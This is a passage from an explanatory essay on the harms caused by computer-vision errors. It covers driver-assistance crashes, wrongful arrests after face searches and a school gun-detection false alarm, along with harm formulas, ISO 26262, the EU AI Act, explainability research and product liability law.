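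A realistic picture could easily be mistaken for stronger evidence than it is. If it shows a truck that the car then hits, investigators will know that the network had some information about the truck, but not why that information did not affect the braking. If the picture omits the truck, the network may have missed it, or may have detected it but drawn the scene badly. The release notes cover the display but not what the car records for investigators, so Tesla may keep more detailed signals elsewhere.

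Engineers can also test an end-to-end system by rerunning the last few seconds before a crash with the pedestrian erased, if the company has kept the video and the exact version of the network. If the network brakes at 0.1 g both with and without her, her presence made no difference to the braking. The engineers can then change her clothing, the lighting or the bicycle to find out what would have made a difference. In a similar test, *DeepXplore* darkened a road image and a driving network steered into a guardrail.

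Such tests could come closer to a model account than anything in the Tempe report. But if the network uses earlier images, the test must include them too, and editing the video may leave traces that affect the result. Only someone with the network's weights, usually the manufacturer, can run the test.

### What the crash rates add

A detailed account of one crash does not show whether a system is more dangerous than human drivers. The best published evidence on that question comes from Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues (2025, *Traffic Injury Prevention*), who compared Waymo's driverless cars with human drivers in the same cities over 56.7 million miles, up to January 2025. Waymo's cars were in 85% fewer crashes with a suspected serious or fatal injury. Such crashes are rare, so the plausible range for that reduction is wide, from 39% to 99%.

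Even the low end of that range would be a large improvement. But the researchers work for Waymo, and the comparison depends on estimates of how many crashes by human drivers go unreported and how similar the roads were. The comparison also describes software from before 2025. By July 2025 Waymo had driven more than 100 million miles and was adding about two million a week, according to NHTSA, so later versions account for most of its driving since then.

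Deaths are harder to compare. The United States has a little over one road death per 100 million miles driven, so average human driving would produce fewer than one death in 56.7 million miles. A fleet could be somewhat safer or more dangerous than human drivers without the difference being detectable over that distance.

The results also do not apply to Tesla's FSD, where a human driver can prevent some of the system's errors and miss others. In its notes for version 15, Tesla claims a 25-fold improvement in the rate of critical interventions. This figure is self-reported and measures interventions rather than crashes.

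Crash rates also leave out errors that don't cause a crash. Waymo reported no collisions from the school-bus fault that led to its recall, so the resulting violations would not have raised its crash rate, even if a child had been about to step into the road.

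## Why do similar errors do such different amounts of harm?

A wrong output from a vision model can lead to an insult, a night in a cell or a death. The reasons for the difference are easier to separate in a short formula:

expected harm per use = chance of an error × chance that the error takes effect before anyone corrects it × severity of the result

An insulting photo label causes harm when somebody sees it, a false face match when police arrest the wrong person, and a missed obstacle when the car hits it. The table gives one example of each. The number of face searches is about the number UK police forces run on the Police National Database in a year. All the other numbers are invented for illustration. Severity is measured in points, and a death counts as a million.

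| | Photo app | Police face search | Car at speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| One use | Labelling one photo | Running one search | Driving one mile |
| Chance of an error | 1 in 10 million | 3 in 10 | 1 in 1 million |
| Chance that it takes effect | 1 in 2 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| Severity | 10 | 10,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Expected harm per use | 0.0000005 | 3 | 0.001 |
| Uses a year | 100 billion | 300,000 | 5 billion |
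| Expected harm a year | 50,000 | 900,000 | 5,000,000 |

The face search does 3,000 times as much harm per use as the car, but the car does more than five times as much harm over a year because people drive so many miles. The yearly totals come from 5,000 insulting labels that somebody sees, 90 wrongful arrests and five deaths.

The photo app ranks last only because each label counts as 10 points. If each label counted as 1,000, perhaps because it also damages the standing of people who never see the picture, the app would do as much harm as the car. No experiment has shown which number is closer to the truth.

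Multiplying only the last two terms gives an average harm per error of 5 points for the label, 10 for the false match and 1,000 for the missed obstacle. In this example a false match is on average only twice as bad as an insulting label, because police arrest so few of the people a search wrongly returns. But the harm from false matches is very unevenly distributed, since one in 1,000 wrongly matched people goes to jail and the rest notice nothing.

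### What affects the last two terms

Extra time to correct an error reduces the chance of harm only if someone uses it to check. A car at highway speed leaves very little time. Joshua Brown had at most 10.4 seconds to respond to the truck at Williston. Detroit police had about ten months between the face match and Robert Williams's arrest, but nobody checked where he had been on the day of the theft.

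A second check helps most when it is independent of the first. Suppose two people each catch 90% of errors. If their mistakes are unrelated, one error in 100 gets past both of them. If they miss the same errors, one in 10 gets through, and the second check adds nothing. The security consultant who picked Williams from a line-up added little to the facial recognition match, because she was comparing his photograph with the same footage the system had used.

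Checking a system's output prevents harm only if the person checking can also stop what happens next. Officers who came to interview Alvi Choudhury laughed at how little he resembled the burglary suspect, but he was already in custody. A Tesla driver can override Autopilot at any moment by braking, but only if they are watching the road.

Severity depends partly on whether anyone can reverse the result. Google could delete a label within hours. A court can release a prisoner and a city can pay compensation, but nobody can give back six months spent in jail or reverse a death.

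Someone who chose to use a system usually gets some benefit from it and can stop using it. Brown had bought his Tesla and switched Autopilot on. But Uber's test car killed Elaine Herzberg, who had not agreed to any part in the test, and most people whose photos are in a police gallery have no way to remove them. Companies have a reason to listen to unhappy customers who can leave, though having chosen a system doesn't make an injury less severe.

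Learning of an error can cause some harms and reduce others. An insulting label hurts the person in the picture only once they learn of it, while a false match tends to do more harm the longer the person doesn't know about it. Kimberlee Williams learned of the face search in her case only later, and by the time the ACLU wrote to the police, the deadline for one of her legal claims had passed.

The table compares the three main cases on these factors.

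| Case | Time to correct the error | Who could have corrected it | Reversible? | Chose to use the system? | Learned of the error | Who investigated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jacky Alciné, Google Photos, 2015 | None before he saw the label | Google | Partly; Google removed the label, but he had already seen it | Yes | At once | Google, which published no findings, and journalists |
| Robert Williams, Detroit, 2020 | About ten months | The detective, the shop's consultant, the magistrate | Partly; release after 30 hours, later $300,000 | No | After his arrest | His lawyers, through a lawsuit |
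| Joshua Brown, Williston, 2016 | 10.4 seconds at most | Brown | No | Yes | Probably never | The NTSB and NHTSA, with data from Tesla |

The fatal crash led to two federal investigations, but Williams had to sue to find out what the police had done, and Alciné depended on Google to investigate itself. When no agency investigates an error, there are few figures to put into the formula.

### A bag of Doritos at Kenwood High School

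Atakishiyev and colleagues argue that the severity of an image error depends on the application. A simple version of this idea is that severity depends on the field, so errors are harmless in photo software but dangerous in policing and driving. A case from Maryland is a good test of this version because the error was a mislabeled object, the sort of mistake a photo app makes.

On the evening of 20 October 2025, Taki Allen, a Black 16-year-old, was waiting with three friends outside Kenwood High School in Baltimore County after football practice. He had been eating Doritos. Omnilert, the software that the county's schools use to search security camera images for guns, flagged him. Omnilert's monitoring staff looked at the image, thought it showed a gun and forwarded it, according to The Baltimore Banner.

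Baltimore County Public Schools' *October 28, 2025 Staff and Community Update* (2025) gives the official timeline. The alert went out at 7:04 p.m., and by 7:06 two school safety officials and a police representative had reviewed and cancelled it. At 7:17 the principal reported the original alert to the school's police officer, who called the local precinct. The first officer arrived at 7:23. Police pointed guns at the teenagers and handcuffed them. International Business Times UK's *AI Flags Bag of Doritos as Gun*, which summarises the lawsuit the four teenagers filed in November 2026, says police searched all of them. CBS News' *Baltimore County students sue over AI system* mentions a search of only one.

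So the second human check worked, but its result got lost. The students' lawyer told WMAR-2 News, in *Students sue Baltimore County schools, police*, that the principal had overridden the cancellation. But The Baltimore Banner reported that the principal told Maryland's Inspector General for Education she noticed the cancellation only after police had cleared the school grounds. The inspector general found that anyone who enlarged the image on a phone could overlook the cancellation message. Fifteen people had received the alert, including ten from the police department, and the principal was supposed to receive it only for information.

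Explanations of the software's mistake differ. Omnilert's spokesman blamed the lighting, the colour of the bag and the way Allen held it. The inspector general concluded that the software had reacted to the position and angle of Allen's hand, not to the bag alone. According to the lawsuit, the software put the probability of a gun at 90%. Such a number, like a "93% match" in a face search, means little unless someone has checked how often alerts with that score are right.

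The inspector general also found no bias, reasoning that the software analyses moving objects and does not use race or gender. This is a weak argument, because a model can make more errors with one group without receiving race as an input. In AlgorithmWatch's thermometer test, for example, recolouring the hand removed the label "gun". Comparing false alerts per hour of footage for Black and white students would provide much better evidence.

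### The same software, with less harm

False alerts are common, but *What is Omnilalert?* (Matthews, 2026) shows that the lawsuit overstates the problem when it says that over 99% of Omnilert's alerts in the county were false positives. The New Republic's *Cops Detained Teens at Gunpoint After AI Misidentified Bag of Chips* repeats that claim as the inspector general's finding. Omnilert's monitoring service filtered out 96% of the objects that the software flagged, and fewer than 1% of the alerts it then forwarded required a call to the police. Out of 1,000 flagged objects, about 40 would reach the school system and fewer than one would need the police. Some of the other alerts showed replica guns or objects that deserved a closer look, so they were not all mistakes.

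The county's staff have received thousands of alerts since 2023. Usually, when one is false, a trained person looks at a picture and cancels the alert, and the student never hears about it. The domain, software and type of error were the same at Kenwood, but people handled the alert differently.

Charles County, also in Maryland, uses the same software but sends its alerts only to the security team, not to principals. Its security director told The Baltimore Banner that the district had had no false positives. He may not count toy guns as false positives, because he also described contacting the parents of children who had been playing with them. Charles County is also smaller, so its clean record is weak evidence. But since principals there don't receive alerts, they could not have passed on a cancelled one.

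Baltimore City, a separate school district, has far more false alerts, but each apparently does much less harm. Its 27 high schools with Evolv weapons scanners process 14,000 entries each morning, about 30% of which set off an alert, according to CBS News' *False alarms, cost with AI weapons detection system in schools*. Nearly all of these roughly 4,200 daily alerts are for laptops, cans and drink containers. The student is at the entrance with the bag, so staff can resolve an alert by looking inside.

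Omnilert defends frequent alerts by arguing that missing a real gun is the worst possible outcome. If a missed gun does 1,000,000 points of harm and a false alert does 1, because somebody cancels it, alerting people makes sense whenever the chance of a gun is above about 1 in 1,000,000. If false alerts do 1,000 points of harm on average, because some bring armed police, the chance has to be above about 1 in 1,000. A very low threshold is therefore reasonable only while cancellations work reliably. Even a very low threshold doesn't guarantee that the software finds every gun. A student injured in a fatal shooting at Antioch High School in Nashville has sued Omnilert, alleging that its software was running but failed to detect the gunman's handgun.

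After the incident at Kenwood, the superintendent of Baltimore County's schools said the program had done its job by prompting people to look, according to CBS News' *A.I. gun detection false alarm at school*. This fairly describes the software's part but leaves out the notification system, which the district also bought.

Police found no weapon and nobody was shot, but The Baltimore Banner reported a month later that Allen was in therapy and avoided the benches where police had stopped him. According to the lawsuit, an officer thanked the students for not running, because running "would have been a real problem". A full estimate of the harm has to include what could have happened. If 1 in 1,000 such stops ended in a death (an invented figure), that risk alone would add 1,000 points to each stop's expected harm.

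### How much depends on the domain?

A phone that fails to recognise its owner's face requires a passcode, which takes a few seconds to enter. The phone compares faces much as a police search does, but the owner is present, knows about the error and can correct it. By contrast, Scott and Yampolskiy describe a face-recognition system in China that publicly shamed a woman as a jaywalker after mistaking her picture on the side of a bus for the woman herself.

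Many errors in driving are harmless as well. A car may slow down for a shadow and merely annoy its passengers. Atakishiyev and colleagues describe how hackers put tape on a speed limit sign, and a Tesla read the limit as 85 mph and accelerated. Such a misreading is dangerous when the car sets its speed by it, but if the car only displays the limit, the driver can see that the number is absurd and ignore it.

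The domain mostly determines the worst possible result, since a car can run someone over and a photo app can't. How the system is used mostly determines how often an error leads to that result. In policing and school security, where people usually have minutes or months to correct an error, use seems to matter more than domain, since the same false alert can end in a deleted message or an armed stop. In fast driving, the domain matters more than it does in those settings, because no procedure can give a driver more time once a truck is across the road, though carmakers can still limit where and how fast their systems drive. Nobody has measured how much each factor contributes, so these comparisons are judgements from a small number of cases.

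Nothing about the software changed between the cancellation of the Kenwood alert at 7:06 and the principal's report at 7:17. Someone could still argue that the alert caused harm because it had moved from the domain of schools into that of policing, but if the domain changed in those eleven minutes, "domain" just means what people do with the output.

### How carmakers rate hazards

Incident lists usually record the type of harm an error caused, but not how much. The OECD's *AI Misidentification Leads to False Arrests and Wrongful Detentions in U.S. Policing*, an AI-generated entry, groups the Kenwood student with a Tennessee grandmother who spent months in jail. It assigns both cases the same two harm types, "Human or fundamental rights" and "Psychological".

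Carmakers rate how much harm a malfunction could do using ISO 26262, the international standard for preventing harm from faulty electrical and electronic systems in road vehicles. Engineers imagine a specific malfunction in a specific driving situation and rate it in three ways.

| Rating | What it measures | Scale |
|---|---|---|
| Severity | How badly people could be hurt | S0 (no injuries) to S3 (life-threatening or fatal) |
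| Exposure | How often the car is in that situation | E0 (almost never) to E4 (more than 10% of driving time) |
| Controllability | Whether drivers or others could avoid the harm | C0 (generally yes) to C3 (fewer than 90% could) |

If any rating is 0, the hazard needs no safety level. Otherwise the standard assigns a level from a table, and adding the three ratings gives the same result. A total of 7 means level A, 8 means B, 9 means C and 10 means D, the strictest. Below 7, ordinary quality control is enough.

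When a car fails to brake for a crossing truck, the severity is S3. The exposure is E3 if cars meet crossing traffic in 1% to 10% of their driving time. If drivers are watching the road and nearly all of them could brake in time, the controllability is C1, and the total of 7 gives level A. If many drivers have stopped watching, the controllability is C3, and the total of 9 gives level C. Tesla and the NTSB disagreed on much the same question of whether a carmaker may count on the driver's attention.

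Severity and controllability correspond closely to the last two terms of the formula. The standard deliberately omits the chance of an error, because the safety level determines how much work engineers must do to make the failure rare. It also excludes the number of cars that have the system, so it can't show how a large fleet changes the ranking of harms.

ISO 26262 covers malfunctions, but NHTSA found no case in which Autopilot had failed to perform as designed. The newer ISO 21448 covers hazards that come from a system's limits when nothing is broken, so it fits the Williston crash better.

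Neither standard is meant for photo apps or police searches, and applying ISO 26262 to them shows why. Its severity ratings cover only physical injury, so the gorilla label would get S0 no matter who saw it or how often. An arrest in which nobody is hurt would also get S0, even if the person spent six months in jail. The Kenwood alert could get S3, because engineers rate the injuries that could happen and police had drawn their guns.

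### How the EU's AI Act sorts uses

The EU's AI Act of 2024 sorts AI systems mainly by purpose. It prohibits some uses, imposes strict duties on a list of "high-risk" ones, requires openness about others, such as chatbots, and leaves most of the rest alone. The Act does not cover the US cases, but its categories show how European law would treat similar systems.

| System | Treatment under the Act |
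|---|---|
| Photo labels | Usually no specific duties |
| Unlocking a phone by face | Not high-risk, because it only confirms a claimed identity |
| Police search with a picture from a past crime | High-risk |
| Live police face recognition in public places | Prohibited, with exceptions for serious cases |
| Driver assistance | Left to vehicle law, which must take the Act's requirements into account |
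| Cameras that look for guns in schools | Not clearly on the high-risk list |

The prohibitions have applied since 2 February 2025. The duties for high-risk systems, which include risk management, record-keeping and human oversight, were due to start in August 2026, but an amending law that entered into force on 27 July 2026 postponed them (The National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026). They will now apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in the Act, such as police face searches, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that other EU safety laws already regulate.

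The Act will require two competent people to separately confirm a face-search match before anyone acts on it, though national law can exempt the police. This would be a modest protection, because both people would compare the same two pictures.

The gap for gun detection is more surprising. The list's education entries cover matters such as admissions, marking and cheating in tests, and its police entries cover tasks such as weighing evidence. Software that detects objects on a school's cameras fits none of these entries well, so a system like the one at Kenwood could be placed in the same category as a holiday photo app.

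When the European Commission considers adding a use to the list, the Act requires it to weigh whether a person can override the system, whether the people affected can opt out, and how easily someone can correct or reverse the result. Nearly the same factors separate the cases above. But the Commission applies them to whole categories of use, so they would not distinguish Charles County's security team from Baltimore County's 15 recipients.

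In its response to the policy paper that preceded the Act, the Montreal AI Ethics Institute (2020) proposed instead that low-, medium- and high-risk systems meet similar compulsory standards, with more explanation required of some than of others. This would have covered gun detection without anyone having to foresee that use. But it would also have put heavy duties on many systems that do almost no harm, leaving regulators less time for the dangerous ones.

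Representational harm also gets little attention under the Act. Protecting people from discrimination is one of its stated aims, but most of its duties apply only to listed uses, and photo labelling isn't one. Separate rules require the makers of the most powerful general-purpose models to assess large-scale risks, including risks to fundamental rights. Google now uses Gemini models to search its users' photos, so those rules might indirectly cover demeaning labels, but they don't specifically require a company to measure how often its model mistakes a Black person for an ape.

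## Would an explanation have prevented the harm or helped those harmed?

Understanding how a false alert at Kenwood High School led to an armed stop does not require knowing why the software reported a gun. But many researchers expect a great deal from explaining models. Baker and Xiang (2023) reviewed the literature in *Explainable AI is Responsible AI* and concluded that explainability is the foundation of fairness, safety, privacy and every other part of responsible AI.

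Part of the disagreement is about words. *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (2016) criticized researchers for using "interpretability" without an agreed meaning. In this section, an interpretable model is one whose own calculations a person can follow. A post hoc explanation comes from a separate tool applied to a finished model whose calculations nobody can follow.

### Interpretable models and explained ones

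Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues that high-stakes decisions should rest on interpretable models. Her main example is software that predicts whether a defendant will be arrested again. COMPAS, a commercial product, uses more than 130 pieces of information, but on data from a Florida county, a model with three short rules about age, sex and earlier offences was about as accurate, and a defendant can check its rules. If clerks get 1% of entries wrong, a form with 130 entries has a 73% chance of containing at least one mistake (1 − 0.99^130).

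Rudin also doubts post hoc explanations. An explanation that always matched the model would be a copy of it, and one that matches 90% of the time is wrong in one case in ten. Even an explanation that reproduces all of the model's predictions can be wrong about how the model made them. For example, if a model uses only age and criminal record, and both are correlated with race, an explanation could attribute its predictions to race, which the model never used. Rudin suggests a law against using an opaque model for certain high-stakes decisions when an interpretable one performs as well.

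Interpretable models are harder to build for images, because a single pixel means nothing to a person. Rudin acknowledges that computer vision has no clear definition of interpretability. She describes a network that compares parts of a new picture with parts of its training pictures. If a bird's head has a similarity of 0.9 to a sparrow's head and its throat 0.5 to a sparrow's throat, and the head counts double, the score for "sparrow" is 2 × 0.9 + 0.5 = 2.3. A person can see which training pictures produced the score. She reports that such networks are about as accurate as the ordinary ones they were built from.

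But the network still uses learned features to measure similarity. A person can see that it compared two throats, but not why it rated them alike. This design would add little to a face search, because every result already takes the same form, pairing a face with a licence photograph that resembles it. In Robert Williams's case, that resemblance misled people.

*In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations of Medical AI* argues, against critics such as Rudin, that even an approximate explanation can make a doctor and an AI system more accurate together. That is plausible for a doctor who can examine the patient and order another test. The claim needs separate evidence for police work, since people in Carragher and Hancock's face-matching experiments often accepted a system's mistakes and overruled its correct answers.

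### When testing may be enough

*Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (Doshi-Velez and Kim, 2017) argues that some systems, such as software that sorts mail by postal code, need no explanation. This is the case if a system's errors have no significant consequences, or if study and long use have given people good reason to trust it. Explanation matters when designers cannot write down everything they want from a system. This differs from ordinary uncertainty, which an engineer can measure and allow for. Nobody can list every situation a car will encounter or every label that would insult somebody. Uber's engineers, for example, had not allowed for jaywalkers.

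Designers have to judge the consequences in advance, which is difficult. In early 2015, a photo app would probably have looked too harmless to need an explanation. The argument also shows only that something is missing from the specification. An explanation helps if it brings the missing item to someone's attention, and researchers can test whether it does.

A rival view, which Grote calls reliabilism in *The Allure of Simplicity*, puts tested performance first. Its defenders in medicine point out that doctors prescribed aspirin for nearly a century without knowing how it worked. A plausible explanation can also be wrong. Surgeons long performed radical mastectomies because they believed that removing more tissue would stop breast cancer from returning, until clinical trials refuted the theory. By the same reasoning, a regulator learns more from a car's crash rate over 100 million miles than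 from an account of the weights in its neural network, and choosing a system people can understand over a more accurate one could lead to more deaths.

This seems right as far as the testing goes. But Grote argues that opacity becomes a problem when it leaves people unsure whether a model will work in new settings. Even in familiar settings, averages can hide problems. In the UK police test, the false match rate was far higher for Black women than for people overall. Unlike a pill, software also changes after it is tested. Waymo's August 2025 update made its cars worse at stopping for school buses.

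*The Fallacy of AI Functionality* (Raji, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) argues that much of this debate skips the prior question of whether a system works at all. The paper sorts 283 reported failures by cause and finds many that no study of a model's features would have fixed. Las Vegas police used "non-suitable" pictures in almost half of one year's face searches. The ACLU used Amazon's software at its default setting to compare members of the US Congress with arrest photographs, and got 28 false matches. Amazon answered that police should set the threshold at 95% or 99%, although its own marketing had used 80% or 85%.

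Raji and colleagues also consider the missing safeguards in the Uber and Tesla crashes more dangerous than the failure to detect a pedestrian or a truck. Their general point fits both crashes well, but they somewhat overstate the official findings, since the NTSB listed Uber's poor supervision only as a contributing factor in the Tempe crash.

However, a system can work for one purpose and fail for another. The UK police software almost always ranked the right person first when that person was in the gallery. When the person was not in the gallery, a search without a threshold returned only innocent people. We therefore can't say whether a system works without specifying the pictures, the people and the use, and Raji and colleagues admit that functionality is hard to define.

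### How a saliency map is made

The best-known post hoc tool for images is the saliency map, which highlights the parts of a picture that mattered most to the result. The simplest version measures how much a slight change to each pixel would change a label's score. Suppose the score for "dog" is 0.600, and brightening one pixel by 0.01 raises it to 0.602. The pixel's sensitivity is 0.002 ÷ 0.01 = 0.2. Software calculates this number, called the gradient, for every pixel at once by working backwards through the network's layers, then shows the most sensitive pixels as the brightest.

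These maps are often speckled and hard to read, so researchers have invented variations. SmoothGrad adds random noise to many copies of the picture and averages their maps. Guided backpropagation produces sharper maps by dropping negative numbers as it works back through the network. Another method multiplies each pixel's sensitivity by the pixel's own value. If the file stores black as 0, this method gives a black pixel no importance, however strongly the score depends on it, which would be a serious flaw in a study of errors involving dark skin.

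A saliency map also doesn't show what the model did with the highlighted area. Rudin shows two nearly identical maps for a photograph of a husky, one for the label "Siberian husky" and one for "transverse flute". An engineer who saw only the first might think the model had a good reason for its answer.

### Do the tools find faults?

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, tested whether such maps depend on the model. They replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers, layer by layer, and remade the maps. Everything the network has learned is in its weights, so a map that explains the network should change. The simple gradient maps did change, but those from guided backpropagation hardly did. With two other methods, the outline of the bird in the picture was still visible after they had randomized several groups of layers.

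In another test, Adebayo and colleagues shuffled the labels on the training pictures, so that a network could only memorise them. Some of its maps still highlighted sensible-looking parts of each picture. Some maps also resembled the output of an edge detector, a simple program that traces outlines and has learned nothing. A map that looks right to a person may therefore show only the object's outline.

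*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) found that whether a tool passes the test depends on the pictures used. Guided backpropagation passed on specially made pictures that contained more than one object. The 2018 results are a good reason to check a tool before relying on it, but they don't prove that the tool never works. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) describes a classifier designed to show which patches of a picture it uses, and its maps changed greatly when the researchers randomised its weights. A map can pass this test and still give people the wrong idea of what the model does, because the test only checks whether the map depends on the weights.

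A harder test is whether a tool can reveal a fault that nobody suspects. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) deliberately trained faulty models. For one, they put a hospital's tag on the hand X-rays of all the youngest children, so that the model learned to use the tag instead of the bones. They then added the tag to other X-rays and counted a model as faulty only if the tag changed its answer to "youngest group" more than 85% of the time. They did the same with a striped pattern and a blurred background.

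Several tools could confirm that a model relied on the tag or the stripes when the researchers knew what to look for, but the tools did worse with the blur. When the researchers examined only pictures without the false clue, as an unsuspecting engineer would, the tools could not reliably distinguish faulty models from sound ones. Some maps also highlighted the clue in models that did not rely on it.

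Adebayo and colleagues then asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a model, whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier. Only one of the three tools helped them recognise the faulty models, and only when the researchers had warned them about possible false clues and those clues were visible. That tool measures how strongly a concept named by the user, such as stripes, affects a label. Google's engineers would have had more time and skill than these volunteers, but the result suggests that such tools are better for checking a suspected fault than for finding an unsuspected one.

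*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) argues, more hopefully, that some post hoc tools may detect unknown false clues. Even if this is right, a person still has to notice the difference in the tool's output and recognise it as a fault.

Explanations in words need the same suspicion. Developers can train a driving model to produce a sentence such as "slowing for the cyclist" along with its braking commands, but the model could learn to write what people usually write about such scenes while something other than the cyclist causes it to brake. Engineers could check the sentence by erasing the cyclist from the video and seeing whether the model still brakes, as they could with a pedestrian after a crash.

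Engineers could test a map that highlights facial features to explain a face match by covering those features in both photographs and checking whether the similarity score falls more than when they cover other parts of the same size. But a map that passes this test would show a detective only which features the software relied on, not how many other people have similar ones.

### What Google could have learned about its label

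Before the release of Google Photos, an engineer with an explanation tool would have needed a reason to examine the label "gorilla". Counting errors would have been more useful. Google could have run the model on photographs of people of every skin colour and read the wrong labels, without having to guess which ones would appear. If the model labelled 1 in 1,000 pictures of Black people "gorilla", a test with 3,000 such pictures would have had a 95% chance of finding the error at least once (1 − 0.999^3,000).

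No explanation on the screen could have helped Jacky Alciné, because he suffered the insult as soon as he saw the label. Afterwards, a published count of the training pictures would have answered his question about Google's sample images. If Google had traced the error to those pictures, it could also have retrained the model and measured the improvement, and it might not have needed to block search words for years.

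### What the magistrate needed to know about Robert Williams

A map of the features behind Robert Williams's match would not have helped the police and could have made a wrong match look better founded. Ordinary facts might have stopped his arrest: the still was poor, the photograph came from an expired licence, and the witness had not seen the theft. These facts belong in an event account, which the magistrate needed before deciding on the warrant and the detective could have written in a paragraph.

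The detective already had the state police's warning that the match was only a lead, but warnings do little when detectives can ignore them. After the arrest, the lawsuit established who had done what. That was enough for Williams to get compensation and for Detroit to change its rules, without anyone having to explain why the model rated the two faces alike.

For Kimberlee Williams, timing mattered more. If her first lawyer had learned in the first week that the case began with a face search, the lawyer could have asked how a bank in Maryland had picked out a woman in Oklahoma. She might then have avoided much of her six months in jail.

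### What an explanation could have done at Williston

Joshua Brown had only seconds to react to the truck, and a car cannot explain an obstacle it has not detected, so an explanation could have helped him only before the trip. Mobileye said after the crash that automatic braking was not meant for crossing vehicles. If Tesla had told owners this in one plain sentence, Brown might have watched the junctions more carefully. That is far from certain, because he had mostly responded to the car's warnings by briefly touching the wheel.

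The period after the crash is a better test of whether explanations prevent harm. They do so only if someone who controls the system acts on them. By the end of 2017, two federal agencies had described the limits of Tesla's braking system. Tesla still let drivers use Autopilot on roads with crossing traffic, and Jeremy Banner died on one in 2019. A fuller account of the vision model might have improved the software, but Tesla already knew enough to restrict where drivers could use Autopilot. After the Tempe crash, by contrast, Uber used what it learned from the log to change how its software tracked people.

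### Plainer measures

Some simpler measures could have affected the same cases, though each has a cost.

| Measure | Case it could have changed | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Count errors for each skin colour before release | The gorilla label | Time, and enough suitable pictures |
| Refuse poor probe images | Robert Williams | Police miss some culprits |
| Require evidence unrelated to the face | Robert Williams, Kimberlee Williams, Angela Lipps | Slower investigations, and some guilty suspects stay free |
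| Switch Autopilot off on roads with crossing traffic | Joshua Brown, Jeremy Banner | Drivers lose a feature they paid for |

Refusing to search with poor images can prevent wrong identifications, but it also loses some right ones. Suppose police run 500 searches with good images, which give 300 right names and 20 wrong ones, and 500 with poor images, which give 100 right and 150 wrong (all invented figures). Refusing the poor images would lose a quarter of the right names and prevent 88% of the wrong ones. A force that wants to keep those 100 leads could still search with poor images but require much stronger evidence before acting on the results.

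None of these measures requires anyone to understand a model's weights, but choosing them does take some knowledge of the system. For example, a company can't limit a car to suitable roads unless it knows which roads are unsuitable. Tesla could have learned that from the purpose of the braking system and from track tests.

Knowing what features a model has learned matters more when its developer cannot restrict its use to avoid the error. Google's image-labelling service labelled a thermometer in a dark-skinned hand as a gun, and Google could not exclude images of dark-skinned hands from the service. It could make the service show the label "gun" less often, which it did, or it could find out what the model had learned about hands and correct that. Research on explanation tools could be very useful for errors of this kind, provided the tools pass better tests than they have so far.

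### A right to an explanation

Article 86 of the EU's AI Act gives some people a right to an explanation after a decision has been made. It applies when an organisation bases a decision on the output of a high-risk system listed in the Act, and the decision has legal or similarly serious effects on someone who believes it has harmed their health, safety or fundamental rights. The organisation must then give that person "clear and meaningful" explanations of the system's role in the decision and the decision's main elements.

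This amounts to an event account and perhaps some of a system account. The article doesn't require anyone to explain learned features. The explanation it does require would be the useful part for a person in Robert Williams's position, but national law can make exceptions, and police could argue that they based the arrest on an officer's own comparison of the photographs. The person also has to know that a system was involved before asking about it.

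Rudin complained that the EU's earlier data-protection law didn't make clear whether an explanation had to be accurate or complete. Courts face a similar problem with the phrase "clear and meaningful", because a simple and convincing explanation can be false.

Article 86 was due to apply from 2 August 2026. It covers only listed high-risk systems, and the main duties for those systems now start in December 2027, so it may have little practical effect before then.

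### Compensation without a full explanation

Another approach is to compensate people even if they can't explain the error. *A risk-based approach to assessing liability risk for AI-driven harms* (Narayanan and Potkewitz, 2024) describes two laws that the European Commission proposed in September 2022. The AI Liability Directive would have made it easier to bring claims that depend on somebody's fault, but the Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal. The second proposal became the Product Liability Directive of 2024, which covers products, including software, that reach the market after 9 December 2026. Products sold earlier remain under the 1985 rules.

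A claimant normally has to prove that a product was defective and that the defect caused the damage. Under the new directive, a claimant who presents a plausible case can ask the court to order the maker to disclose relevant evidence. If the maker refuses, the court must presume a defect. If technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove the defect, the causal link or both, the court must also presume what the claimant cannot prove, as long as the claimant shows that it is at least likely. The maker can try to rebut the presumption.

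The table shows how the two laws would treat similar cases in the EU.

| Case | Article 86 | Product Liability Directive |
|---|---|---|
| Insulting photo label | No, because photo labelling is not on the list | Only for medically recognised psychological harm |
| Wrongful arrest after a face search | Possibly, unless national law makes an exception | No cover for lost liberty itself, though physical or medically recognised psychological injury could count |
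| Death in a car with driver assistance | No, because vehicle law covers it | Yes, if the car or its software was defective |

The directive would help most in a case like Williston, because the family might not have to prove which part of the system failed to detect the trailer. They would still have to persuade a court that a car that does not brake for crossing trucks is probably defective, and Tesla could answer that the driver was supposed to be watching. The presumption would do less to settle that dispute than it might seem, because the dispute is about how much safety people are entitled to expect from driver assistance.

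Makers also keep the defence, described by Narayanan and Potkewitz, that the scientific and technical knowledge of the time could not have revealed the defect. A company might cite the poor results of explanation tools to argue that nobody could have found a fault in its model's weights. The claimant's best answer would be that a test on a few thousand ordinary photographs would have revealed the fault.
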